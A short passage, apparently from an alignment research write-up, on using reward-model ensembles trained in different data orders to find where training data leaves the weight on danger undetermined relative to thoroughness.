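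Varying only the random seed across an ensemble may not help with a late feature, because every member still learns thoroughness first. Developers could vary the training order instead. In the earlier linear example, the thorough answer's lead in a conflict pair ranged from 1.8 to 4.0 across the three training orders. All three models give labellers' choices in the training pairs a probability of at least 98%, so they would disagree mainly on conflict pairs. Developers could infer from this disagreement that the training data hadn't determined the weight on danger, although all three models would still prefer the thorough answer.
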